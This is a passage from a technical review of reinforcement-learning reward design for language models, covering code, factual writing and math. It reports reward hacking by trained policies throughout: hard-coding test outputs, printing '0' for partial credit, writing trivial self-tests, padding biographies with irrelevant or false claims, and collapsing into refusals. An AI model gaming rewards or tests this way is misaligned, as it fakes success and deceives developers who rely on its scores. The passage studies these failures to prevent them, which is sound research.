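Wong and colleagues also changed how often honest work succeeds. They kept the whole-output reward and built three training sets of equal size, of which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. All ten unmonitored runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and even the policies that hacked scored about 4 percentage points higher on a common programming test afterwards. To check whether easy problems had only delayed the hacking, they extended the easy runs to 800 steps, and the results barely changed.

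With only ten runs per set, a split at least as favourable to the easy set would turn up about 4% of the time even if difficulty made no difference. The later onset, which they found to be highly significant, strengthens the evidence that difficulty matters.

GRPO may reinforce hacks less on easy problems because more honest programs tie with the hack at the top score, and each tie lowers the hack's advantage. In a group of 16 programs, a hack has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only success, +1.73 if there are also three honest solutions, and +0.88 if there are eight.

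Partial credit only narrows the reward gap between the hack and the programs that score below it. That may be why raising the rate of honest success visibly affected how many runs hacked, while giving failed programs partial credit had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues didn't try partial credit on the easy set, where the two effects might have added up. For a developer worried about attacks on the evaluation, their results favour choosing problems that the policy can sometimes solve over changing the reward's shape.

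### Credit that a policy can collect without trying

The clearest case of a policy exploiting partial credit for code comes from *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to write programs in many programming languages. In a side experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on competition problems in Lua and gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer, while a program that passed all the tests still earned 1.

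During training, the average reward from the 0.2 credit rose faster than the average reward from full solutions. The policy often wrote that it was producing a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". The trained models fully solved fewer problems than the project's comparison model on two test sets, and far fewer on the one from the same source as the training problems.

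It is easy to work out when printing "0" pays. Suppose an honest program is correct with probability p and stops with an error with probability c. Its expected reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − c), and the fake program earns a certain 0.2. The fake wins if

$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p - c) < 0.2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{c}{4}$$

If honest attempts crash 40% of the time, printing "0" earns a higher average reward on every problem that the policy solves less than 10% of the time. The policy also keeps getting this kind of credit after it stops attempting a problem, and without attempts it never finds a solution for training to reinforce.

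*Agnostics* gave credit for code that ran cleanly, which any trivial program can do. Passing a share of the tests without solving the problem is harder, but sometimes only slightly. Many programming problems have a common default answer, such as 0 or "no", and a program that always prints it will pass every test that expects it.

The developers of DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open programming model from 2025, decided against partial credit. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a news article published by DeepLearning.AI, they wanted to prevent the model from developing behaviours based on flaws in the reward. A program earned a reward only if it passed all of a problem's 15 most challenging tests within a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. The developers judged a test's difficulty by the length of its input.

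Because a program must pass all 15 tests, hard-coding a few answers earns no reward. Long inputs and a time limit rule out programs whose method is correct but too slow for large cases. The rule is a precaution, and it doesn't measure how much hacking a reward for the share of tests passed would have caused.

A whole-output reward protects against hard-coding only if some of the tests are hidden from the model. Some problems in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a system that generates tests for training, had a single public test, which also appeared in the question. A program that just prints that test's answer passes every test, so it gets a reward of 1 under both whole-output and partial-credit schemes. The researchers removed such problems from the training data to prevent hacking.

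### Which reward trains the better programmer

Apart from hacking, partial credit might be worth using if models learned more from it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with groups of ten, 60–70% of the groups gave no training signal under the whole-output reward. Partial credit sharply reduced that share.

Several teams have compared models trained with the two kinds of reward. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes training a model with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed. Training was faster because the developers discarded only a third as much data for lack of variety in the rewards. After 250 steps, however, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, than a model trained with the pass-or-fail reward. Its output length also grew more slowly during training.

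The most thorough comparison is *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained three models on 3,521 problems for 768 steps, changing only the reward. For one model they repeated the comparison with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each output with the average of the others in its group, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes every test. The figures in the table are averages over two sets of test problems.

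| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all tests | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all tests | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt per problem (pass@1), the two rewards score about the same, except on Qwen3-4B, where the whole-output reward is ahead by 2.2 points. With sixteen attempts (pass@16), the whole-output reward scores higher in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Each gap is small enough to be chance in a single run, but chance is less likely to produce four gaps in the same direction. If two models have the same pass@1, the one with the lower pass@16 has its successes concentrated on fewer problems, so partial credit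 seems to have slightly narrowed the range of problems the models can solve.

Partial credit gave the main GRPO run a faster start, but the lead faded as training went on. Li and colleagues tried to keep the early gain by using partial credit for the first 256 steps and the whole-output reward for the rest. This run scored 40.6 on pass@1 and 57.8 on pass@16, almost the same as using the whole-output reward from the start. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either. The policies from the two rewards solved and failed the same training problems, except for 97 of the 3,521.

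### Why more signal taught so little

The rewards in the partial-credit run were not too coarse. Of the groups whose scores varied, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and nearly half of the programs in those groups scored between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether these scores pushed the policy in the right direction.

Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every program in the policy's group had failed at least one test, and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then applied the single update that the failed group would cause and measured whether it made the correct program more probable. Under the whole-output reward the update is zero, because all the scores are 0. Under partial credit the update was not zero, but it made the correct program hardly any more likely. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct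 program to the group, the correct program's probability rose clearly under both rewards.

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into helpful failures, which were close to the correct program and needed a small repair, and harmful ones, which used a different algorithm, were too slow or were fitted to the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of failure. On 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), training would have reinforced at least one harmful program while discouraging at least one helpful one.

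In one example, a problem asks for the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345, for each cell of a grid of numbers. A program that multiplies everything into one very large integer and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program is closer to the right method but has a logical error and passes fewer tests, so partial credit gives it a lower reward than the slow program. Submitting the slow program isn't cheating in the way that replacing a test function is, but both raise the reward without bringing the policy closer to a program that works.

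The percentages depend on one model, which compared each failure with its own solution and so could have counted a legitimate alternative algorithm as harmful. The measured updates don't have this weakness, and they agree with the disappointing scores. But they describe a single step early in training, and many small steps might add up to an effect that one step doesn't show.

A second explanation, from *Beyond Binary*, is that most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in one large collection, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times in five before training. When the reward is the average over all tests, a policy gains more from passing a few more easy tests than from passing a hard one for the first time.

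Wang, Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests, each of which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, each of which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones, and may therefore contain the idea that the problem requires. The share of tests is 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B. Their remedy is to give each test the weight

$$w = \frac{e^{-2\rho}}{N(\rho)}$$

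where ρ is the proportion of programs in the group that pass the test and N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. The numerator alone gives a hard test about 4.5 times the weight of an easy one, which is not enough. A still wins, by 13.5 to 10.85. Dividing by N(ρ) makes the hundred easy tests share one allotment and the ten hard tests another, and B wins by 0.41 to about 0.14.

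In their experiments, the policy had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. The next table gives the percentage of problems it solved on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The combined versions give partial credit for each attempt and add a whole-output reward at the end. That final reward is slightly lower if the policy needed more attempts, and it isn't divided by the standard deviation.

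| Reward | Without the added whole-output reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| No partial credit | 31.61 (standard GRPO) | 34.68 |
| Share of tests | 29.41 | 35.75 |
| Share, weighted by difficulty | 35.23 | 35.11 |
| Share, weighted by difficulty and number of similar tests | 37.62 | 40.44 |

The plain share scored 2.2 points below standard GRPO on these problems, in the same direction as the results in *Magistral* and most of those from Li and colleagues. On the other four benchmarks, it was slightly ahead on two and behind on two. Adding the plain share to the whole-output reward gained about a point. With the full weighting, the gain was almost six points, so partial credit can help if the weights correct for the many near-duplicate tests.

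Wang, Liu and colleagues write that weighting by difficulty alone underperformed standard GRPO, especially on the harder benchmarks, but their Codeforces figure for it is 3.6 points higher than standard GRPO's. Li and colleagues found no benefit from a similar weighting, although they sorted tests into three fixed difficulty levels and gave the policy only one attempt.

These benchmarks measure how many programs work, not how many cheat, and the weighting could encourage cheating. In the example with 110 tests, the 100 easy tests are worth 0.15 in total and the 10 hard ones 0.67. If the inputs and answers of a few hard tests leaked into the prompt, hard-coding two of them would earn nearly as much as solving every easy test. The added whole-output reward would give no credit for this, but the partial-credit reward would.

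### Gates and protected tests in larger projects

Training on whole software projects brings a different kind of test into the reward. The policy has to change an existing program, and developers check that the requested change works and that everything else still does. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) treats the two differently. If the P tests cover the existing behaviour and the F checks cover the requested behaviour, the rule amounts to

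$$R = \prod_i P_i \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_j F_j$$

A code reward can equal the share of requested checks the agent meets, but drop to 0 if the agent breaks any existing test. An agent that meets 3 of 12 requested checks without breaking anything then earns 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0. This prevents the agent from gaining reward by breaking old features to add new ones, and still gives it a graded signal when it only partly finishes the task.

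When a reward requires a program to pass every test, each added test raises the chance that a correct program will be failed wrongly by at least one. A developer who adds this requirement therefore has to remove unreliable tests first, such as those whose result depends on timing.

Requiring all tests to pass does not stop an agent that tampers with the tests, since forged results pass too. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) trains agents to repair software with a reward of 1 or 0. To evaluate an attempt, it starts a fresh copy of the project, applies only the agent's changes, restores the protected test files to their original state and then runs the tests, so edits to those files gain nothing under any reward scheme. It also excludes attempts that failed because of a technical fault, such as an unreachable server, instead of scoring them 0, which removes one source of false alarms. Restoring the test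 files does not stop a program from hard-coding answers, so the choice between partial credit and a whole-output reward still matters for that exploit.

### When the policy writes its own tests

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied a policy that writes the tests itself, unlike the cases above, where someone else wrote them. They built the environment to represent, on a small scale, future situations in which human overseers depend on an AI system for part of the evaluation.

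The policy, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a simple programming task and writes ten tests for it. A judge model scores each test between 0 and 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests together cover the whole problem. The policy then writes a program and earns partial credit for this step based on how many of its own tests the program passes. Writing too few tests or long code incurs small penalties. Because the original model could already solve most such tasks, Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. They note that this probably affected what the policy explored.

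Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of both steps. In ten runs, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the task. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on held-out tests of good quality.

The judge's rule resembles precision without recall because it penalises a wrong test but not ten correct tests of the same easy case. The policy can therefore pad its list with easy tests, even though the number of tests is nearly fixed.

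Trivial tests make every unit easier at once, and a whole-output reward increases the gain from a trick that does this. Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare partial-credit and whole-output rewards, but rewarding the model only when all ten tests pass would probably not have helped.

Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the shape of the reward but changes which step it affects. Training adjusts the test-writing step using only the judge's score for the tests, and the code-writing step using only the tests passed, so writing a trivial test no longer brings a higher reward later. Policies trained this way had a lower measured reward than those from ordinary training but did better on the held-out tests, with exactly the same scores from the judge.

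Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is incomplete. The policy can see all ten tests when it writes its code, so it could still write a program that recognises each input and prints the expected output. That hack takes a single step, so separating the steps doesn't prevent it. It gets the full reward whether the reward is for passing all the tests or a share of them.

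## Factual text: no false claim, or a share of true claims

Like the policy in *MONA* that wrote its own tests, a policy that writes a biography decides which units the verifier will check.

### Splitting a text into claims

Researchers usually check long factual text in three steps. A language model splits the text into *atomic claims*, each stating a single piece of information. A search tool collects evidence on each claim, and a model then decides whether the evidence supports that claim. For example, the sentence "She was born in Lyon in 1901 and trained as a pharmacist" yields three claims, and the model can accept two and reject the third.

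FActScore (2023) and VeriScore (2024) are two well-known versions of this procedure. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), FActScore's way of extracting claims works only for biographies. VeriScore also covers other subjects. It extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each claim refers to.

If the text makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is

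$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

and its hallucination rate is 1 − P. A policy can raise its precision without knowing anything more about its subject. Suppose it writes a biography with 30 claims, 9 of them true, so that precision is 30%. If it deletes everything except the one claim it is surest of, precision rises to 100%. Padding works too, and adding 30 well-known truths about chemistry raises precision to 65%. Neither change helps a reader who wants to know about the chemist.

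Cutting claims isn't always reward hacking, though. A policy that removes the 21 false claims and keeps the 9 true ones also writes a shorter biography with 100% precision, and developers want this result. A drop in length is therefore not enough to show hacking, and the number of true claims that remain matters more.

The earlier rules for when an extra unit raises the expected reward also apply to claims. The next table gives them for a claim that is true with probability x, and adds the rules for two rewards that researchers have used for factual text, S/(T + 1) and a fixed penalty per claim. The last column applies each rule to a text with 40 claims, 30 of them true.

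| Reward | Adding the claim pays if x is above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S/T | the current precision | 75% |
| S/(T + 1) | the current reward | 73% |
| F1, with K expected claims and S < K | half the current F1 | 38% for K = 40 |
| True claims minus a cost ε for every claim | ε | ε at any length |
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | never pays | never pays |

The F1 score here combines precision and recall. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of true claims in the answer and K is the number that evaluators expect from a good answer.

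*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses the reward with a fixed cost per claim. The policy writes a list of claims, each with a stated confidence, and earns

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false. An output that breaks the required constraints earns −1. The cost ε discourages the policy from adding claims that it doubts, but every trivial truth still earns 1 − ε.

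Splitting a text into claims also lets developers reward its parts separately. *Think Through Uncertainty* applies the reward only to the words that state the claims. FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels each sentence as desirable or undesirable and trains on those labels together with a label for the whole response.

Amatya and colleagues tested FactAlign and found that the model Huang and Chen had released scored 2.68 points higher on an F1 measure than the same model before FactAlign training. They then retrained a small model without some of the general-purpose prompts in the original training mixture. Its score fell by 2.64 points, compared with a published gain of 24.8. Huang and Chen had also found no gain without those prompts. The improvement therefore depended on the choice of prompts, and it is unclear how much the sentence labels added.

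### Training on the share of true claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore as the reward in reinforcement learning. The original program took about two minutes to score one response, which is too slow when training needs thousands of scores. They ran the claim extraction, searches and checks in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds.

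In their experiments, optimising for factuality alone could make the policy write much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well could produce answers that were detailed and precise but barely about the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

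Their final reward has three terms. For a response with T claims, F of them true, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second increases with the number of true claims, with diminishing returns. The third is 1 if a judge model rates the response better than one from a reference model. A response in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1.

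Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples of reasoning about facts. They then trained it with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They repeated the training with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. The win rate in the next table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

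| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
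| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained on precision and detail had the best factuality figures in the table, but its answers were the least liked because it had added true general statements that did little to answer the question. The relevance term prevented most of this, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version trained on precision and relevance as their main model. It made 23% more true claims than the original model, and its precision was 23.1 points higher.

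Training on the precision term alone increased the number of true claims, although precision rewards cutting claims. The extra 1 in the denominator probably explains this. One true claim earns 1/2 and ten earn 10/11, so a policy that can write more true claims gains by doing so. Amatya and colleagues point out that the formula favours longer answers at equal precision even when λ is 0.

The larger detail weight shows how rewarding detail separately encourages false claims. Without the detail term, an extra claim in the earlier example (40 claims, 30 of them true) raises the reward if it is at least 73% likely to be true. With λ = 0.1 and a natural logarithm, the threshold falls to about 65%. The trained model made 44.2 true claims per answer instead of 29.0, and 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8.

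Language models extracted and checked the claims and judged the answers, and no people verified the results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per response for human checking. They used different models for the training reward and the final evaluation, though, so the policy can't have simply learned one judge's biases.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with about a tenth of the original training. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the average number of true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reward stayed flat, so this run may have been too short. The model trained this way included true claims irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of its biographies. When the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

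### When every extra fact pays

Wong and colleagues, who built the coding environment in which a policy could replace its own tests, also built one for writing biographies. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps to write one-paragraph biographies of historical figures without reasoning first. The reward separately scored the number of claims, the proportion that were true, and quality as rated by a judge model. The policy gradually learned to include many claims at the expense of accuracy.

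Adding mostly false claims can raise a reward that combines detail and correctness. Suppose the detail score is the number of claims divided by 20, the correctness score is the share that are true, and the reward is their sum. A biography with 10 claims, 9 of them true, scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. If the policy adds ten claims, seven of them false, the biography has 20 claims, 12 of them true, and scores 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6.

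If the detail score counted only true facts, as in the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, the shorter biography would score 1.35 and the longer one 1.2, so the extra facts would no longer raise the reward. When a policy can raise one term of a sum at the expense of another, training will favor the easiest ways to do so, and false facts are easier to produce than true ones.

### One check for the whole response

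Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) dropped partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

Before training, the researchers collected questions that real users had asked chatbots, searched the web for each one and stored up to ten pages. They discarded questions with fewer than three usable pages. During training, a retrieval program selects the eight passages that best match the policy's response. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, then receives the question, the passages and the whole response together and checks for contradictions. It is instructed not to treat omissions as errors and to accept statements that the passages neither confirm nor contradict.

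Checking the whole response in one pass was two to four times as fast as verifying each claim separately. It also keeps false alarms from accumulating across claims.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using groups of eight responses, to compare Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward. The next table gives hallucination rates and measures of general ability. The long-form rate is the share of incorrect claims, averaged over biographies and texts about other real-world subjects, many of them rare. The short-form rate is the share of wrong answers to short questions when the model is allowed to say it doesn't know. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to rate answers to open-ended requests, and the last column is the average over ten tests, including mathematics and programming.

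| Model and reward | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 14.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 12.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 57.5 |
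| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 12.5 | 58.2 |

On long text, the benefit of Binary RAR differs between the two models. For the 8B model, it reduced hallucination only 3.1 points more than VeriScore, and on the texts about other subjects the two were nearly tied at 29.2 and 29.5. The larger benefit was in quality, since VeriScore lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR lowered it by 0.8. For the 4B model, Binary RAR reduced long-form hallucination 9.2 points more than VeriScore, but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points. The evidence that partial credit severely harms answer quality therefore comes mostly from the 8B model.

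After training with Binary RAR, the 8B model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model therefore shortened its biographies mostly by omitting claims it would have gotten wrong.

The biographies still averaged five incorrect claims each, so a strict whole-output reward would have given most of them 0. The verifier used in training was more lenient than the evaluation because it rejected a response only when a passage contradicted it. The training questions also covered many other subjects. These two differences may have kept the reward from being 0 almost everywhere.

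Two other things complicate the comparison with VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, and the VeriScore runs ended after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000. With more training, VeriScore might have reduced hallucination further, probably with a greater loss of quality. Their VeriScore reward also appears to be the plain share of supported claims, without a relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that term necessary, and the win rate fell to 43.5% when they trained without it, so a loss of quality was to be expected.

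### What made the difference

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward resists hacking because it gives no partial credit for stylistic changes that inflate a graded score. They tested this explanation by training with several variants of the reward.

| Reward | What the verifier checks | How the verdicts become a reward | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Whether evidence supports each claim | Share of claims | General or irrelevant truths, lower quality |
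| Binary VeriScore | Whether evidence supports each claim | 1 or 0, with the cutoff at a share of 0.5 | Still sensitive to style, lower quality |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Whether evidence contradicts each claim | Share of claims without a contradiction | True but less relevant statements, lower quality |
| Rating-based RAR | Whether evidence contradicts the response | Rating from 0 to 10 | Styles that the verifier favours |
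| Binary RAR | Whether evidence contradicts the response | 1 or 0 | Quality preserved |

The result for binary VeriScore shows that a reward of 1 or 0 isn't enough by itself. Binary VeriScore still averages over the claims, so true claims can make up for false ones. A response with 4 true claims out of 10 fails, but it passes if the policy adds three trivial truths, because 7 of 13 claims are then true.

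The cleanest comparison is between Binary RAR and the rating-based version, which uses the same verifier and the same kind of evidence. Under its instructions, the verifier rates its confidence about whether the response contains an error, rather than the share of claims that are true. It gives 3 or 4 for one clear contradiction and 8 to 10 when it is nearly certain there is none. A policy can therefore raise its rating without correcting anything, by writing in a way that makes the verifier more confident that there is no error.

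None of these variants gave a reward of 1 only when every extracted claim passed. Such a variant would have separated the effect of the all-or-nothing rule from the effect of reading the response as a whole. Chen, Asai and colleagues show the variants only in a scatter plot, which makes the size of each loss hard to judge. Their experiments support Binary RAR as a complete method more strongly than they support the whole-output principle.

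Another part of the package is the penalty for drifting from the original model. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The policy that maximises this objective gives response y to question x the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

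A reward of 0 or 1 raises the probability of every flawless response, detailed or vague, by the same factor relative to rejected responses, e^(1/β). At β = 0.001 this factor is so large that rejected responses practically vanish, while accepted responses keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model.

A graded reward changes those frequencies. At the same β, a response that scores 0.05 higher than another has its probability multiplied by an extra factor of e^50. Training to convergence would leave almost only the top-scoring responses, including any that reached the top by padding. This makes precise the claim that a binary reward does less damage to quality, because it removes bad answers without ranking the good ones.

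Even so, a perfect filter favours short answers, because a larger share of them pass. Suppose the reference model writes a long biography 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and that 1% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones contain no errors. After filtering, 77% of the remaining biographies are short. Real training stops well before this optimum, and GRPO's normalisation changes the balance between reward and penalty, but training still favours short answers.

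Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this happen with β = 0.001, when the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. With β = 0.003, its answers stayed informative. They don't say which model they used for this test. Their main run on the 8B model used 0.001 without a large loss of quality, while the 4B model used 0.003, so a value that is safe for one model may be too weak for another.

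*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its all-or-nothing reward required every sentence to have support, and in early runs one model's responses became much shorter within a few training steps. The paper attributes this to shorter answers being less likely to contain an unsupported sentence. To prevent it, the paper rewards answers for including the content they should as well as for avoiding errors.

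Binary RAR also doesn't check relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe an extreme policy that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. This policy would also earn the full Binary RAR reward. Only the KL penalty discourages it, by keeping the policy close to a model that already answers the question.

### Credit for "I don't know"

Binary RAR had its largest advantage on short questions, where the policy could earn the reward by admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns a. If the policy's best guess is right with probability q, guessing earns q on average, so admitting ignorance pays when

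$$a > q$$

Graders usually give a short answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Saying "I don't know" then earns a = 0, while even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average, so training on this reward teaches the policy to guess. Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" contradicts no document and earns a = 1, so a doubtful answer can never earn more on average.

By this reasoning alone, a policy trained with Binary RAR should refuse every question. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing this. The smallest change that raises the reward is to keep the answers that are usually right and replace those that are usually wrong. The original Qwen3 model could already express uncertainty, so training only had to make the model do so more often.

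On PopQA, a set of short questions on people and things of varying fame, the trained 8B model declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model declined 27.5%. Wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and right answers fell from about 49% to 44%.

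Training did not erase the model's knowledge. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required it to answer every question, it scored 20.6% on PopQA, up from 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, up from 48.2%.

KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy has probability q of being right, guessing earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, which is more than the reward for admitting ignorance only when q is above two-thirds.

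Even this more balanced reward was unstable. Amatya and colleagues found that the policy collapsed into refusing when they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped an initial stage of supervised training. The released KnowRL model declined most questions in the SimpleQA test, and its score rose partly because the metric excluded those questions.

Refusing to answer is usually a poor choice in long texts, because the policy could leave out the doubtful claims and write the rest. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used five sets of long-answer prompts to test models trained to abstain, and scored the answers with VeriScore's F1. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 65.63 to 30.24, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 55.78 to 7.90.

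A partial-credit reward can favor responses that contain more true claims. F/(T + 1) gives 0 to a response that only says "I don't know", which contains no claims, and 0.5 to a response with one true claim. Binary RAR gives 1 to both, and to a page of text with no errors.

### Repeating the comparison

Luo and colleagues also trained five models with both rewards, as baselines for their own method. Their VeriScore reward included the detail and relevance terms. The table gives the average F1 over the five sets of prompts.

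| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards are within 0.7 points of each other on every model. Binary RAR is slightly ahead on three models and VeriScore on two, which is about the split expected by chance if the rewards performed equally.

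Luo and colleagues did not reproduce the published gains in precision for either reward. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues had raised the precision of Qwen3-8B from 23.8% to 54.2% with Binary RAR, but in Luo and colleagues' runs it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised F1 by more than six points, almost entirely through recall. Precision stayed near 63%, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported a gain of 23 points for the same model on a similar set of prompts.

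This weakens the rerun as evidence that the rewards are equivalent. Two ineffective training runs would also produce similar scores, and researchers often put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own. The F1 score also doesn't capture the problem that separated the rewards in the original study, because it counts irrelevant truths as successes. A fairer test would train a model with each reward until precision improved by a similar amount, then compare the quality of the answers.

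Amatya and colleagues trained five methods, not including Binary RAR, on a single base model and found that none improved on it significantly overall. Changing the source of evidence, the expected number of claims or the judge model shifted the scores more than any training method did. The 3.1-point difference between Binary RAR and VeriScore in the 8B model's long-form hallucination rate could easily come from such choices. The 12.5-point loss on AlpacaEval is larger and comes from a different kind of test, but it too depends on one judge model's preferences.

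## Step-by-step reasoning: credit for each correct step

A wrong step in a derivation can invalidate every step after it, whereas a false claim in a biography doesn't make the other claims false. Partial credit is also easier to inflate for reasoning than for facts, because the policy's output determines how the reasoning is divided into steps.

### Judging the answer or the steps

*Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models that learned from final answers gave wrong answers about as often (23.5% of the time) as models that imitated human-written steps (22.3%).

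The methods differed in the reasoning behind their correct answers. Among solutions with a correct answer, annotators found a wrong step in 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% of those from the best process-based method. These estimates are rough. The 12.4% is an average over annotators, and would be 2.1% if both had to agree on an error or 22.8% if one were enough. Still, the usual whole-output reward in mathematics checks only the final answer, so it can reward a solution whose reasoning is wrong.

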